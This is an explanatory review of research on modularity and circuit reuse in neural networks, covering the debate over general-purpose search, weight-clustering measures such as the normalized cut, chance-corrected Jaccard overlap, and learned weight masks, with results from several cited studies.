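# Modularity and Circuit Reuse Across Tasks in Trained Neural Networks: What Has Been Measured

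## The question and how it can be tested

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. One trained network often handles many tasks, as when the same language model translates, does arithmetic, writes code and plans a trip. Such tasks share some steps, and ordinary training does not dictate where in the network a shared step takes place. One part might carry it out for every task, each task might have its own part for it, or the parts might be too mixed to separate. A part that does the same job in several tasks is called a *task-general component*. Research on modularity and circuit reuse tries to find out whether trained networks contain such components and what jobs they do.

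A neural network consists of units, also called neurons, connected by weights that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its activations (the numbers its units hold) from those of earlier layers. Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each transformer layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (feed-forward) block, which contains many neurons, processes each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks both read from the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position, and add their results to it for later layers to use.

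A circuit is a small set of components, with their connections, that causes a particular behavior. Researchers find circuits mostly by interfering with the network. In ablation, they disable a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and see what fails. In activation patching, they replace a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. A researcher might record one attention head while a model answers 3 + 4, insert that recording while the model answers 3 + 5, and check whether the answer moves from 8 toward 7.

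Researchers have not settled which components to count. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that tries to explain networks by their inner workings, points out that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations seem to span several layers. Heads and neurons are convenient to list, but a network's real functional parts may cut across them.

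### Why a network might contain one general planner

Reuse matters first of all for learning. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give the example of a network that uses one part for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. If it learns a better method of arithmetic while working on calculus, its arithmetic in physics does not improve.

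Some AI safety researchers also ask the question because it bears on planning. In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked on the forum LessWrong whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. The forum's index page, *Agent-Structure Problem*, defines the problem as whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agentic, usually one that includes a search procedure. Garrabrant saw the obvious counterexample, a giant lookup table that stores a response to every input. The reply was that some earlier process had to fill in the table, and that process may have the agent-like architecture.

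John Wentworth stated the problem more firmly in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). He hopes to show that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. The search process must be a real subsystem, mostly isolated from the rest, that takes in a goal and outputs a plan. Wentworth would not accept a proof that the system merely behaves as if it had one. One commenter doubted that good agents need this separation and sketched a planner that repeatedly samples possible world models and slightly adjusts its plan according to how well each model fits. This program would arrive at the same plan as one with separate parts, though more slowly, and nobody reading its code would find a stored world model.

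Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2022) argued in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that training should produce a general planner. The post defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it. This is broader than the usual meaning of search, which is generating several candidate plans, evaluating them and selecting one.

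Hard problems break into smaller problems of the same type. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same method with new endpoints. A search process that accepts any goal can therefore call itself on the smaller problems, which a process with one fixed goal cannot do. Efficient search also needs rules of thumb, and Wentworth gives two reasons why these need not tie it to one task. First, a planner can produce them by a general recipe, such as ignoring most of the constraints and using the solution to the easier problem as a guide. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives straight-line distance to the exit as the guide. Second, many rules of thumb depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For someone with a full calendar, "find a free slot first" helps with meetings, holidays and grocery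 trips.

The last step in the argument is that training favors compact solutions. A solution that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it fills more of the space of possible weights and training is more likely to find it. Varied training problems also require solutions to be general. Together, these pressures should favor a few general components over many specialized ones, and Wentworth thought it relatively likely that a reusable search module would emerge that takes an explicit objective as input. If such a module existed, changing its objective might make the system safer.

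The compactness step drew the most serious objection. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the post, argued that the usual training methods favor small weights (weight decay penalizes the sum of their squares), which is not the same as favoring short descriptions. Vendrov added that if most parameters were free, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance collapsed after about a factor of two. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a solution with half its directions free would already be a very large target, and that favoring small weights may turn out to be nearly the same as favoring short descriptions. They did not settle the disagreement. Vendrov still expected search-like algorithms more than before, because of the general recipe for rules of thumb, but thought the argument from self-calling search applied only to recurrent networks, which feed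 their output back into themselves, and not to transformers.

### Many shallow circuits instead

A LessWrong post of 17 March 2026 presents the opposite picture. It tries to explain why language models had become very capable without behaving like relentless optimizers. It proposes that a language model resembles a lookup table whose entries are circuits instead of answers. Each circuit is shallow, because one pass through the network allows only a limited number of sequential steps. The circuits can feed one another, and they overlap in the same units. A quick, shallow selection process picks the circuits that suit the problem. The post's evidence is an informal observation that models stuck on a problem seem to try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to build a complicated new plan.

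A literal lookup table is easier to exclude. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) calculates the minimum size of such a table. Storing n input–output pairs with all entries distinct takes at least 2n log₂(2n) bits even under the best encoding, or about 22,000 bits for a thousand pairs. A program that computes the answers stays the same length however many inputs are tested, and any program shorter than the bound cannot be a table. As a commenter on the paper noted, however, most real programs mix calculation and lookup, and the shallow-circuits view proposes exactly such a mixture.

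The post's author conceded that long written reasoning complicates this view, because it lets a model chain many passes together. Others replied that the number of circuits that fit into a given number of weights is lower than the post's estimate, and that short circuits triggering one another in series could add up to something quite agentic.

If Wentworth is right, a network trained on varied problems should contain a part that is active when it plans a journey, a proof or a chess attack, and disabling that part should damage all three abilities but not unrelated ones such as recalling capital cities. If the shallow-circuits view is right, disabling any one circuit should damage performance on only a narrow band of inputs, and different kinds of planning should fail separately. Both views allow small pieces to be reused. A circuit that copies a name from earlier in the text would be useful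 to a general planner and to a collection of shallow routines, so finding it in several tasks hardly favors either view. Only a shared component that itself plans would favor Wentworth's view, and evidence that networks search is separate from evidence that they reuse components.

### Structure, function and two kinds of economy

Testing whether tasks share parts of a network requires a definition of a part. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of modularity. A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with dense connections within them and sparse connections between them, and functionally modular if those groups perform distinct functions. A *module*, in the sense that matters for reuse, must meet both criteria. It is a set of weights or units that performs an identifiable function and can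 be separated from the rest of the network.

Béna and Goodman tested whether the first kind brings the second. They built small recurrent networks out of two groups of 25 neurons and gave each group its own image of a handwritten digit. The right answer depended on the digits and on whether both were odd or both even, so in principle each group could read its own digit and needed only one bit from the other. The experimenters then varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that were present. The usual score for structural modularity in this arrangement is

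Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which is 0.5 when the groups have no connections between them and 0 when they are fully connected. A score above 0.4, which counts as very modular, means that fewer than one in nine of the possible connections exist. Even there the groups specialized only weakly on all three of the measures used, and specialization rose sharply only close to the maximum. These are toy networks, but they are enough to show that a clean wiring diagram does not guarantee a clean division of labor.

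Within function, specialization and reuse are distinct. *Specialization* means using different parts for different functions. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) tests for it by checking whether a function consistently recruits only a sub-component of the system. *Reuse* means using the same part wherever the same function is needed. A network can pass the test for specialization without any reuse, because it may have a separate, dedicated part for the same function in each task.

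### One adder, two adders or a tangle

Take a network of 1,000 units that performs two tasks. In the first it receives two prices and states the total. In the second it receives the weights of two suitcases and answers whether together they exceed 50 kilograms. Both tasks need addition. Suppose that each task depends on 100 units, and consider three ways of building the network:

- (a) One adder of 60 units serves both tasks, and each task has 40 further units of its own.
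- (b) Each task has its own adder of 60 units, an exact copy of the other, plus its 40 further units.
- (c) The two tasks draw on 80 of the same units, but each of these does a little of several jobs at once, and what its activity stands for differs between the tasks. No subset of units is an adder.

Kumar and colleagues' ideal is a *unified factored* representation, like (a), in which one mechanism handles each regularity and independent things stay separate. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce the opposite, a *fractured entangled* representation. It is fractured as in (b), because the network holds the same concept (their example is how to add numbers) in disconnected, redundant pieces, and entangled as in (c). They compare it to software full of copied and pasted code. Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. One network, which people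 had bred by repeatedly choosing among variants, drew a skull and had orderly internal parts. A network trained in the standard way to draw the same skull had disorderly parts. They only conjecture that large language models share this defect.

Three common tools would give the following results on the imaginary network. The overlap column gives the number of units that the two tasks' circuits share, divided by the number in either circuit.

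| Construction | Clustering the weights | Overlap of the two circuits | Disabling the units that add in the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One shared adder | Three groups, one of them linked to both others | 60/140 = 0.43 | Both tasks fail |
| (b) Two copies | Two groups with almost no links between them | 0/200 = 0 | The first task fails, the second is unharmed |
| (c) Entangled mixture | No clean division | 80/120 = 0.67 | Both tasks get worse |

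Clustering gives its clearest result for (b), the network with no reuse. The two groups in (b) compute the same thing, but this is visible in the wiring only if someone compares them weight by weight, and two adders trained separately would not match even then. Overlap is highest for (c), which has no adder to share. A high overlap therefore shows that two tasks depend on the same units, but does not show whether those units do the same job in both.

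Ablation distinguishes the cases better, but (a) and (c) still look similar because it impairs both tasks in each. A third task that needs no addition helps to separate them. Disabling the adder in (a) should not affect this task, while ablation in (c) may well impair it too. Activation patching helps more. An experimenter could record the activity of the 60 adding units in (a) while the network totals prices of 20 and 25, then insert it while the network totals suitcase weights of 20 and 35 kilograms. The real total is 55, which is over the limit, but the network should answer as if it were 45. The same patch in (c) would probably produce nonsense, because the activity represents different things in the two tasks.

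Redundancy can also mislead analysts. If the second adder in (b) could take over when the first one fails, disabling either copy alone would do no harm, and they might conclude that neither matters. Béna and Goodman cite neuroscience work showing that single-lesion experiments can be an insufficient or even biased guide to what a region does. Researchers have run a similar double-addition test on real networks using learned weight masks, which are patterns of kept and deleted weights.

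### Shared information without shared parts

Case (b) also shows why shared information is poor evidence of a shared component. Suppose the shortest description of the adder takes K bits. Two unrelated parts of that size would take about 2K bits to describe, but two identical adders take only K bits plus a short instruction to repeat. Each copy therefore contains almost all the information in the other, even though they share no weights.

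This bears on the argument for one general planner. The shortest descriptions of (a) and (b) are almost the same length, so a pressure toward short descriptions would hardly favor either. A pressure toward fewer or smaller weights would favor (a), other things being equal, because the second copy in (b) doubles the weights used for the adder. But the shared adder needs connections from both tasks and some way to keep their numbers apart, which separate copies don't need. Whether sharing still saves weight overall would have to be measured.

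Several theorems about capable agents concern information in this sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to generalize across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's choices. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, show that an optimal deterministic policy carries exactly n log m bits about an environment with n states and m actions, if all possible dynamics are equally likely beforehand. With 100 states and four actions, that is 200 bits, whether the agent computes its actions with a planner or reads them off a list. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) ties the speed-up a solver can gain from past data to shared algorithmic information, which two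 copies of an adder provide as well as one does. All three results constrain what information a successful system must contain but put little constraint on how it arranges that information.

The arrangement does matter once training resumes. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied networks that computed the absolute value of a number, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built some by hand so that one mechanism produced both arms of the V, and trained others from scratch. They then repeatedly retrained each network on positive inputs only, toward a different slope and back, and checked how well it still handled negative inputs. The unified networks lost substantially less of this ability, though a new slope too far from the old one could break their mechanism too. By analogy, improving the adder helps both tasks in (a) and only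 one in (b), while in (c) improving it for one task may harm the other.

### How much overlap chance produces

The overlap figure in the table is the *Jaccard overlap*, also called intersection over union. For two sets A and B it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

and it runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. On its own a value such as 0.1 means little, because two sets picked at random also share some members. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, derived the expected value for ecologists who compare which species live on which islands, and the result carries over to units in a network. Suppose that each unit falls into A with probability p and, independently, into B with probability p. It lands in both with probability p², and in at least one with probability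 2p − p². The expected overlap is the ratio of the two:

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

For two random sets of 100 units out of 1,000, p is 0.1 and the expected overlap is about 0.053, or 10 shared units out of 190. Random sets of this size mostly share between 4 and 16 units, an overlap of roughly 0.02 to 0.09. The shared adder's overlap of 0.43 is far above that range. The two copies' overlap of zero is below it, so the tasks share fewer units than random sets would.

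The overlap expected by chance rises quickly with the size of the sets. Two random sets that each contain half of a network's units have an expected overlap of a third, and at nine tenths the expected overlap is 0.82. Chung and colleagues therefore subtract the expected value from the observed one before judging a similarity. The corrected value still needs careful interpretation in a network, because the correction assumes that every unit is equally likely to belong to a circuit. Units that help with reading any prompt will appear in nearly every circuit, and they raise the overlap above chance even for tasks that have nothing more specific in common.

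## Clustering a network by its weights

Researchers can look for structural modularity in a trained network's weights without choosing any tasks or running the network. A network's *clusterability* is how well its units divide into groups, with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) develops a way to measure this and applies it to image classifiers of several sizes.

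### The normalized cut

Their method turns the network into a graph, a set of points connected by lines. Each neuron is a point, and lines connect neurons in adjacent layers. A line's strength is the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons, so a strong negative connection counts as much as a strong positive one. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each point is a channel, the output of one filter over the whole image. The strength of a line between two channels is the sum of the absolute filter weights that lead from one to the other.

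The next step divides the points into k clusters, X₁ to Xₖ, and scores the division by its *normalized cut*, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the lines that leave cluster i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the strengths of all lines at each of the cluster's neurons, so a line between two members counts twice. For two clusters, each of volume 20, with lines of total strength 2 between them, the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2.

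A low n-cut means the network divides cleanly into clusters. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads out of it, which is 10 percent in this example. If the two clusters were random halves of the network, the share would be about half and the n-cut about 1. With 12 random clusters of equal size, the share would be about 11/12 and the n-cut about 11.

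Finding the best division would take far too long, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation, *spectral clustering*, with k set to 12. It starts from the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where A lists the strength of the connection between every two neurons and D lists each neuron's total. It then computes the 12 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and those with small eigenvalues assign similar numbers to strongly connected neurons. Every neuron thus gets 12 coordinates, and k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points, sorts the neurons into 12 clusters. In a network made of 12 disconnected pieces, all neurons in a piece would have the same coordinates.

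The paper calls a network *absolutely* clusterable if its n-cut is low. A low n-cut can arise by chance, since a few strong weights among many weak ones will produce some clusters wherever they lie. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights at random within each layer, clustered the shuffled network, and repeated this 50 times. A network is *relatively* clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled versions.

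When the researchers asked for two clusters instead of 12, small networks trained to read digits had an n-cut of 0.33, close to that of the tidy example above. But their shuffles also scored 0.33, probably because any layered network can be cut in two between an early layer and a later one. With four, seven or ten clusters, the trained networks scored lower than their shuffles, as they did with 12.

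### What trained networks score

The small networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Before training, their n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. The researchers pruned some networks, deleting weights during further training until 90 percent were gone, and trained some with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. They also trained VGG networks, a family of deeper convolutional classifiers, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows n-cuts averaged over five training runs.

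| Network | Trained | Shuffled | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Small, digits, dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Small, digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Small, digits, pruned, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs, dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs, pruned, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

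Pruning lowers the n-cut of the small networks, and dropout widens the gap between networks and their shuffled versions. The effect of dropout is surprising, because randomly removing a neuron's inputs might be expected to make it spread its weights widely. The pruned VGG networks without dropout had much higher n-cuts than their shuffled versions. The shuffled versions probably have such low n-cuts because a few weights dominate, and rearranging them leaves small groups of neurons almost cut off from the rest.

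Even the best of the small networks is far from a set of separate parts. An n-cut of 8.35 means that about 70 percent of a cluster's connection strength leads out of it, compared with 77 percent in the shuffled networks. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Six large classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, were also each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but their n-cuts were only about 1 to 7 percent below the shuffled average. ResNet-50, for instance, had an n-cut of 4.125, while its shuffles averaged 4.185. Such a small difference is detectable because the shuffles' n-cuts barely vary. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six, 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94, so nearly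 all of its clusterability came from how its designers had laid out the layers.

Filan and colleagues also tested whether training produces clusters regardless of what the network learns. They gave small networks 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, too many to memorize, and found no clusters beyond those in the shuffles. With only 3,000 such images, networks without dropout memorized every label, and all ten became relatively clusterable (8.75 against 9.15 after pruning). So clusters come with learning, even when the network only memorizes labels that have no regularities to divide among specialized parts, which makes it risky to read a cluster as a module.

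### Independent subproblems

If clusters reflect a division of labor, tasks that split into independent parts should produce more clusters. Filan and colleagues tested this with images that each contained two digits side by side. In one version, the two digits were the same, and the network had to name that digit. In the other, the digits were unrelated, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. A network could solve the second version by reading each half separately and then combining the results.

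Computing the sum raised relative clusterability. After pruning, networks that computed it had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles (lower means more clusterable), while networks that named the repeated digit had 8.92 against 9.04. Absolute clusterability did not rise consistently. In a repeat of the experiment with pictures of clothes, the networks that computed the sum had the higher n-cut, 8.64 against 8.45, although it was still further below that of their shuffles than the other networks' was.

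A network can score high on this test by duplicating a function. It must read a digit in each half of the image at the same time, using different input weights for each half. The obvious solution is two digit readers side by side, as in the case of the two adders. A high score here would therefore be evidence for specialization by location and, if anything, against reuse.

Another experiment does reward reuse. A network received two numbers, x and y, and had to output 512 polynomials built from the same eight terms, such as x²y. Each term appears in 256 of the polynomials, so computing it once and passing it to all 256 outputs would save a lot of computation. After pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 8.01, against 9.30 for their shuffles, a wider gap than for any of the digit networks. This is consistent with the networks having one shared part per term, but n-cut measures only wiring,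 so it cannot show whether any cluster computes x²y.

Filan and colleagues came closest to testing a network with two tasks when they trained networks on a mix of digits and pictures of vertical lines to be counted. They expected a lower n-cut than for either kind of image alone, since different regions could handle different inputs. Without dropout, networks trained on lines alone scored 7.36 and networks trained on digits alone scored 8.88. The mixtures scored 7.96 and 8.26, depending on whether the two kinds of image shared labels. The line pictures are artificial, and the researchers doubted that the result would generalize, but it does not support the idea that two tasks split a network in two.

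### Whether the clusters do anything

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the clusters were functionally specialized. They split each cluster by layer, because neurons at different depths tend to represent different things. They then compared each piece with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer, so that a large cluster would not seem important merely because of its size.

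They ran two kinds of test. In the lesion test, they disabled a group and measured how much accuracy the network lost and how unevenly the drop was spread across classes. Disabling a group that handles only ships, for example, should mainly reduce accuracy on ships. In the feature test, they used an optimizer to construct an image that excites the whole group as much as possible. If one image strongly excites all of a group's neurons, those neurons probably respond to related things.

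For effect sizes they used 2x/(x + μ), where x is the cluster's value and μ the average of its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means that the cluster's value is about 10 percent higher. The averages for clusters based on the weights of the whole network were:

| Network | Accuracy lost | Unevenness across classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected, digits | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
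| Small convolutional, digits | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | not reported |

In all five networks, more clusters ranked among the groups most damaging to disable than would be expected by chance. But in the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, disabling a typical cluster reduced accuracy roughly half as much as disabling a random group, so a few very important clusters stood out among many unimportant ones. Hod and colleagues count this as a success because they want to pick out groups worth studying. The result is weaker support for the claim that weight clustering divides a network into its functional parts.

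In the feature test, clusters responded to common features more often than random groups did, but the average effect for weight clusters never exceeded 1.10. Hod and colleagues also clustered neurons by how correlated their activity was, which gave much larger effects on CIFAR-10, up to 1.38.

Disabling a cluster spread the losses *more* evenly over the classes than disabling a random group did. If each class were a task, a shared component would produce this pattern, but so would an entangled group, as in the imaginary network with the adders.

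Béna and Goodman set the wiring of their networks themselves. For their networks of two equal groups, if all connections have the same strength, the n-cut equals 1 − 2Q, where Q is their modularity score. Their groups still hardly specialized at a Q of 0.4, which corresponds to an n-cut of 0.2, the same as in the two-cluster example. Clusters in trained networks are much less separate. In Béna and Goodman's networks at Q = 0.4, the share of connection strength leading out of a group is a fifth of what random groups would have, compared with about three quarters in Filan and colleagues' best small digit network.

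This dissociation is unlikely to come from a single flawed measure of function, because Béna and Goodman used three measures that agreed qualitatively. They trained a new output layer to recognize each digit from one group's activity alone, silenced one group to see which digit's recognition suffered, and checked whether a group's activity stayed similar when only one of the two digits stayed the same. They found that the groups specialized only when the two parts of the input were meaningfully separable, and most readily when resources such as neurons and connections were scarce. Specialization also changed from one time step to the next as information passed between the groups.

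### Training networks to be clusterable

Ordinary training produces only faint clusters, so several researchers have tried to strengthen them. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, multiplied the initial weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, and then trained as usual. In pruned digit networks, this lowered the n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75 with no loss of accuracy. It had much less effect on small convolutional networks, and VGG networks initialized this way were not relatively clusterable. Penalizing the eigenvalues that govern the n-cut also lowered it in a small pruned network, from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 percent.

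Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, placed a network's neurons in space and penalized each connection in proportion to its length. The idea came from brains, where longer connections use more resources. Ordinary training doesn't favor short connections, since swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, changes neither the network's errors nor the usual penalties. With the length penalty, networks trained on simple tasks developed modules visible to the eye.

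Transformers are harder to cluster by weights because neurons in different MLP blocks have no weights directly between them. The blocks connect only through the residual stream, so the neuron-to-neuron graph that Filan and colleagues used does not exist for the model as a whole. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) instead clustered the inputs and outputs of one weight matrix at a time. Their score is the share of squared weight inside clusters, which is 0.5 by chance for two clusters. An image classifier scored about 0.6, and Pythia-70m, a small language model, gave similar results.

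They then fixed the clusters in advance, as arbitrary blocks of equal size, and trained the network with a reward for concentrating its weights within them. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo a fixed number perfectly while all its components became completely clusterable. The February 2025 version of the paper also reported that clusters specialized. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with four clusters, one was necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and in the language model GPT-2 small, most predictions needed only one or two of the four clusters.

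In a revised abstract, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues withdraw that conclusion and now report that the clustered models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones but show no more task specialization. The revision covers more language models, including Gemma, which they tested on chemistry text. The new result agrees with the one from Béna and Goodman's toy networks, but the setting is much more realistic and the training itself imposed the structure. Smaller circuits are useful for analysis, but they may simply result from having fewer connections between blocks.

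### Clustering by use instead of wiring

Recent studies of language models mostly do not build their graphs from raw weights. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) links parts of a model through the skills they serve, and *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) links units whose activity is correlated. Both then look for densely connected groups, as Filan and colleagues did.

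The largest effort of this kind is *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), by Shilov, Fel and colleagues, from the interpretability company Goodfire. They ran ten million prompts through the open model Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they used gradients to estimate how much every MLP neuron contributed to the predicted next token, and kept the top five in each layer. They linked two neurons if both made these lists together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to group the neurons into communities. These links show that the model relies on both neurons for the same predictions, whereas a weight shows only that one neuron could influence another.

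The method also includes causal tests. A community counts as explaining part of a prediction if removing it changes the prediction substantially, and if keeping it while removing nearly all other MLP neurons in the same layers changes the prediction little. One community of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Their layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, and the prediction changes little when all are removed except these six and four others that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. Removing any one of the six has almost no effect because the others compensate.

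Communities of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. Of the communities that Shilov and colleagues classified with the help of another language model, 42 percent complete common phrases, 20 percent suppress particular words, and under 4 percent retrieve information or compute. The communities that compute include some good candidates for reuse, such as a group of 42 neurons that contributes to explicit multiplication, factoring numbers and converting kilometers to miles.

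The method probably underestimates such reuse. It examines only the last position in each prompt, so it misses mechanisms that work across several positions. Like Filan and colleagues' algorithm, its clustering algorithm also puts every neuron in exactly one community at each level of detail. A neuron that takes part in two mechanisms can be grouped with only one of them, so clustering is most likely to misplace the neurons that several tasks share.

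## Learned weight masks

A *weight mask* is a learned pattern of kept and deleted weights that isolates the part of a frozen network needed for one task. Researchers choose a function first and then look for the weights that perform it, whereas with clustering they group neurons by the network's wiring and then have to find out what each group does. The same weight can appear in several masks, so the method can detect a part that several tasks share.

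Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used masks to test trained networks for both specialization and reuse. They masked weights rather than neurons because two functions can pass their results through the same neuron while computing them with separate weights. Counting shared neurons would then exaggerate how much the functions have in common.

### Training a mask

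The procedure begins with a network that already performs its full task almost perfectly. The researchers freeze its weights and choose a subtask, such as the additions in a mixture of additions and multiplications. Each weight gets a number l and is kept with probability σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), which starts at 0.9. Each training step randomly keeps or deletes each weight according to its probability, runs the remaining network on the subtask, and adjusts the values of l to reduce errors. The mask must either keep a weight unchanged or delete it, because a mask that could scale weights might change what the network computes.

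The random decision uses the *Gumbel-Sigmoid* formula:

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature, which Csordás and colleagues set to 1. The weight stays if s is above 0.5. This happens when U₁ is greater than U₂ raised to the power eˡ, which has probability σ(l). If l is 0, for example, the condition is U₁ > U₂, which has probability 0.5.

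Rounding s to 0 or 1 creates a difficulty, because a tiny change in l almost never changes the rounded value, so training gets no hint about which way to move l. The *straight-through estimate* gets around this:

b = [1(s > 0.5) − s]ₛₜₒₚ + s

The term 1(s > 0.5) is 1 if s is greater than 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and "stop" means that training treats the bracket as a constant. The two s terms cancel, so b is exactly 0 or 1, and the network multiplies the weight by b. But the gradient of the error with respect to l passes only through the last s, which changes smoothly with l.

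Without a penalty, the mask would keep many useless weights. Csordás and colleagues therefore add α times the sum of all l to the loss, which pushes each l down unless the subtask needs that weight. If α is too small, functions seem to share more weights than they do, and if it is too large, the mask drops necessary weights. They raise α until a mask trained on the full task begins to lose accuracy, then lower it slightly. The final mask keeps every weight with σ(l) above 0.5.

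They then run two tests. A network with the mask for subtask A should perform A and fail at subtask B. The inverse mask, which deletes exactly the weights that the mask keeps, should do the opposite. They also compare masks by their Jaccard overlap and by *intersection over minimum*:

IoMin(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

This overlap measure is 1 whenever one mask contains the other. However, they rely mainly on accuracy, because nobody knows how much overlap to expect in a network that reuses its parts.

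### One adder or two

To test specialization, Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network with layers of 2,000 units and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. Each network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and two extra inputs specified which one to perform. The addition and multiplication masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication needed about 3.8 times as many weights as addition. This difference would limit the Jaccard overlap to 0.26 even if multiplication used every addition weight, which would make IoMin 1.

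To test reuse, the researchers trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. One adder would be enough for both. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, so it did not have to duplicate the adder, unlike in the clustering experiment, where the network received two digits side by side. The masks for the two additions shared few weights. Results for the LSTM were similar whether it received one pair at a time or both at once.

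The table shows accuracy in percent after deleting the weights in one mask. The LSTM figures for the two additions come from the version that received both pairs together. Guessing would score about 1 percent.

| Task and network | Deleted weights | Accuracy on the same operation | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two additions, feedforward | Pair 1 | 20 | 94 |
| | Pair 2 | 21 | 92 |
| Two additions, LSTM | Pair 1 | 2 | 100 |
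| | Pair 2 | 2 | 99 |
| Addition and multiplication, feedforward | Addition | 13 | 69 |
| | Multiplication | 17 | 20 |
| Addition and multiplication, LSTM | Addition | 2 | 6 |
| | Multiplication | 2 | 1 |

The networks separated two copies of the same operation much more cleanly than two different operations. Weight sharing depended mostly on where the inputs and outputs were, and hardly on whether the functions were alike. A feedforward network with the addition mask tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. The LSTM tended to give answers that were neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations were less separate.

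The double-addition result might come only from the pairs' separate inputs and outputs, since deleting pair 1's input weights would ruin performance on pair 1 regardless of what the hidden layers did. Csordás and colleagues therefore restored all the input and output weights that the full task needed and deleted pair 1's weights only in the hidden layers. The LSTM then scored 16 percent on pair 1 and 97 percent on pair 2, and the feedforward network scored 7 and 62 percent, so the separation extends into the hidden layers.

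The network was not cleanly divided into two adders, however. When the researchers left the input and output layers unmasked and deleted one pair's hidden weights, accuracy was still about 90 percent on both pairs. The network apparently contained spare routes to each sum, which the full-task mask had removed because they weren't needed, so each pair's mask had isolated one sufficient route but not the only one.

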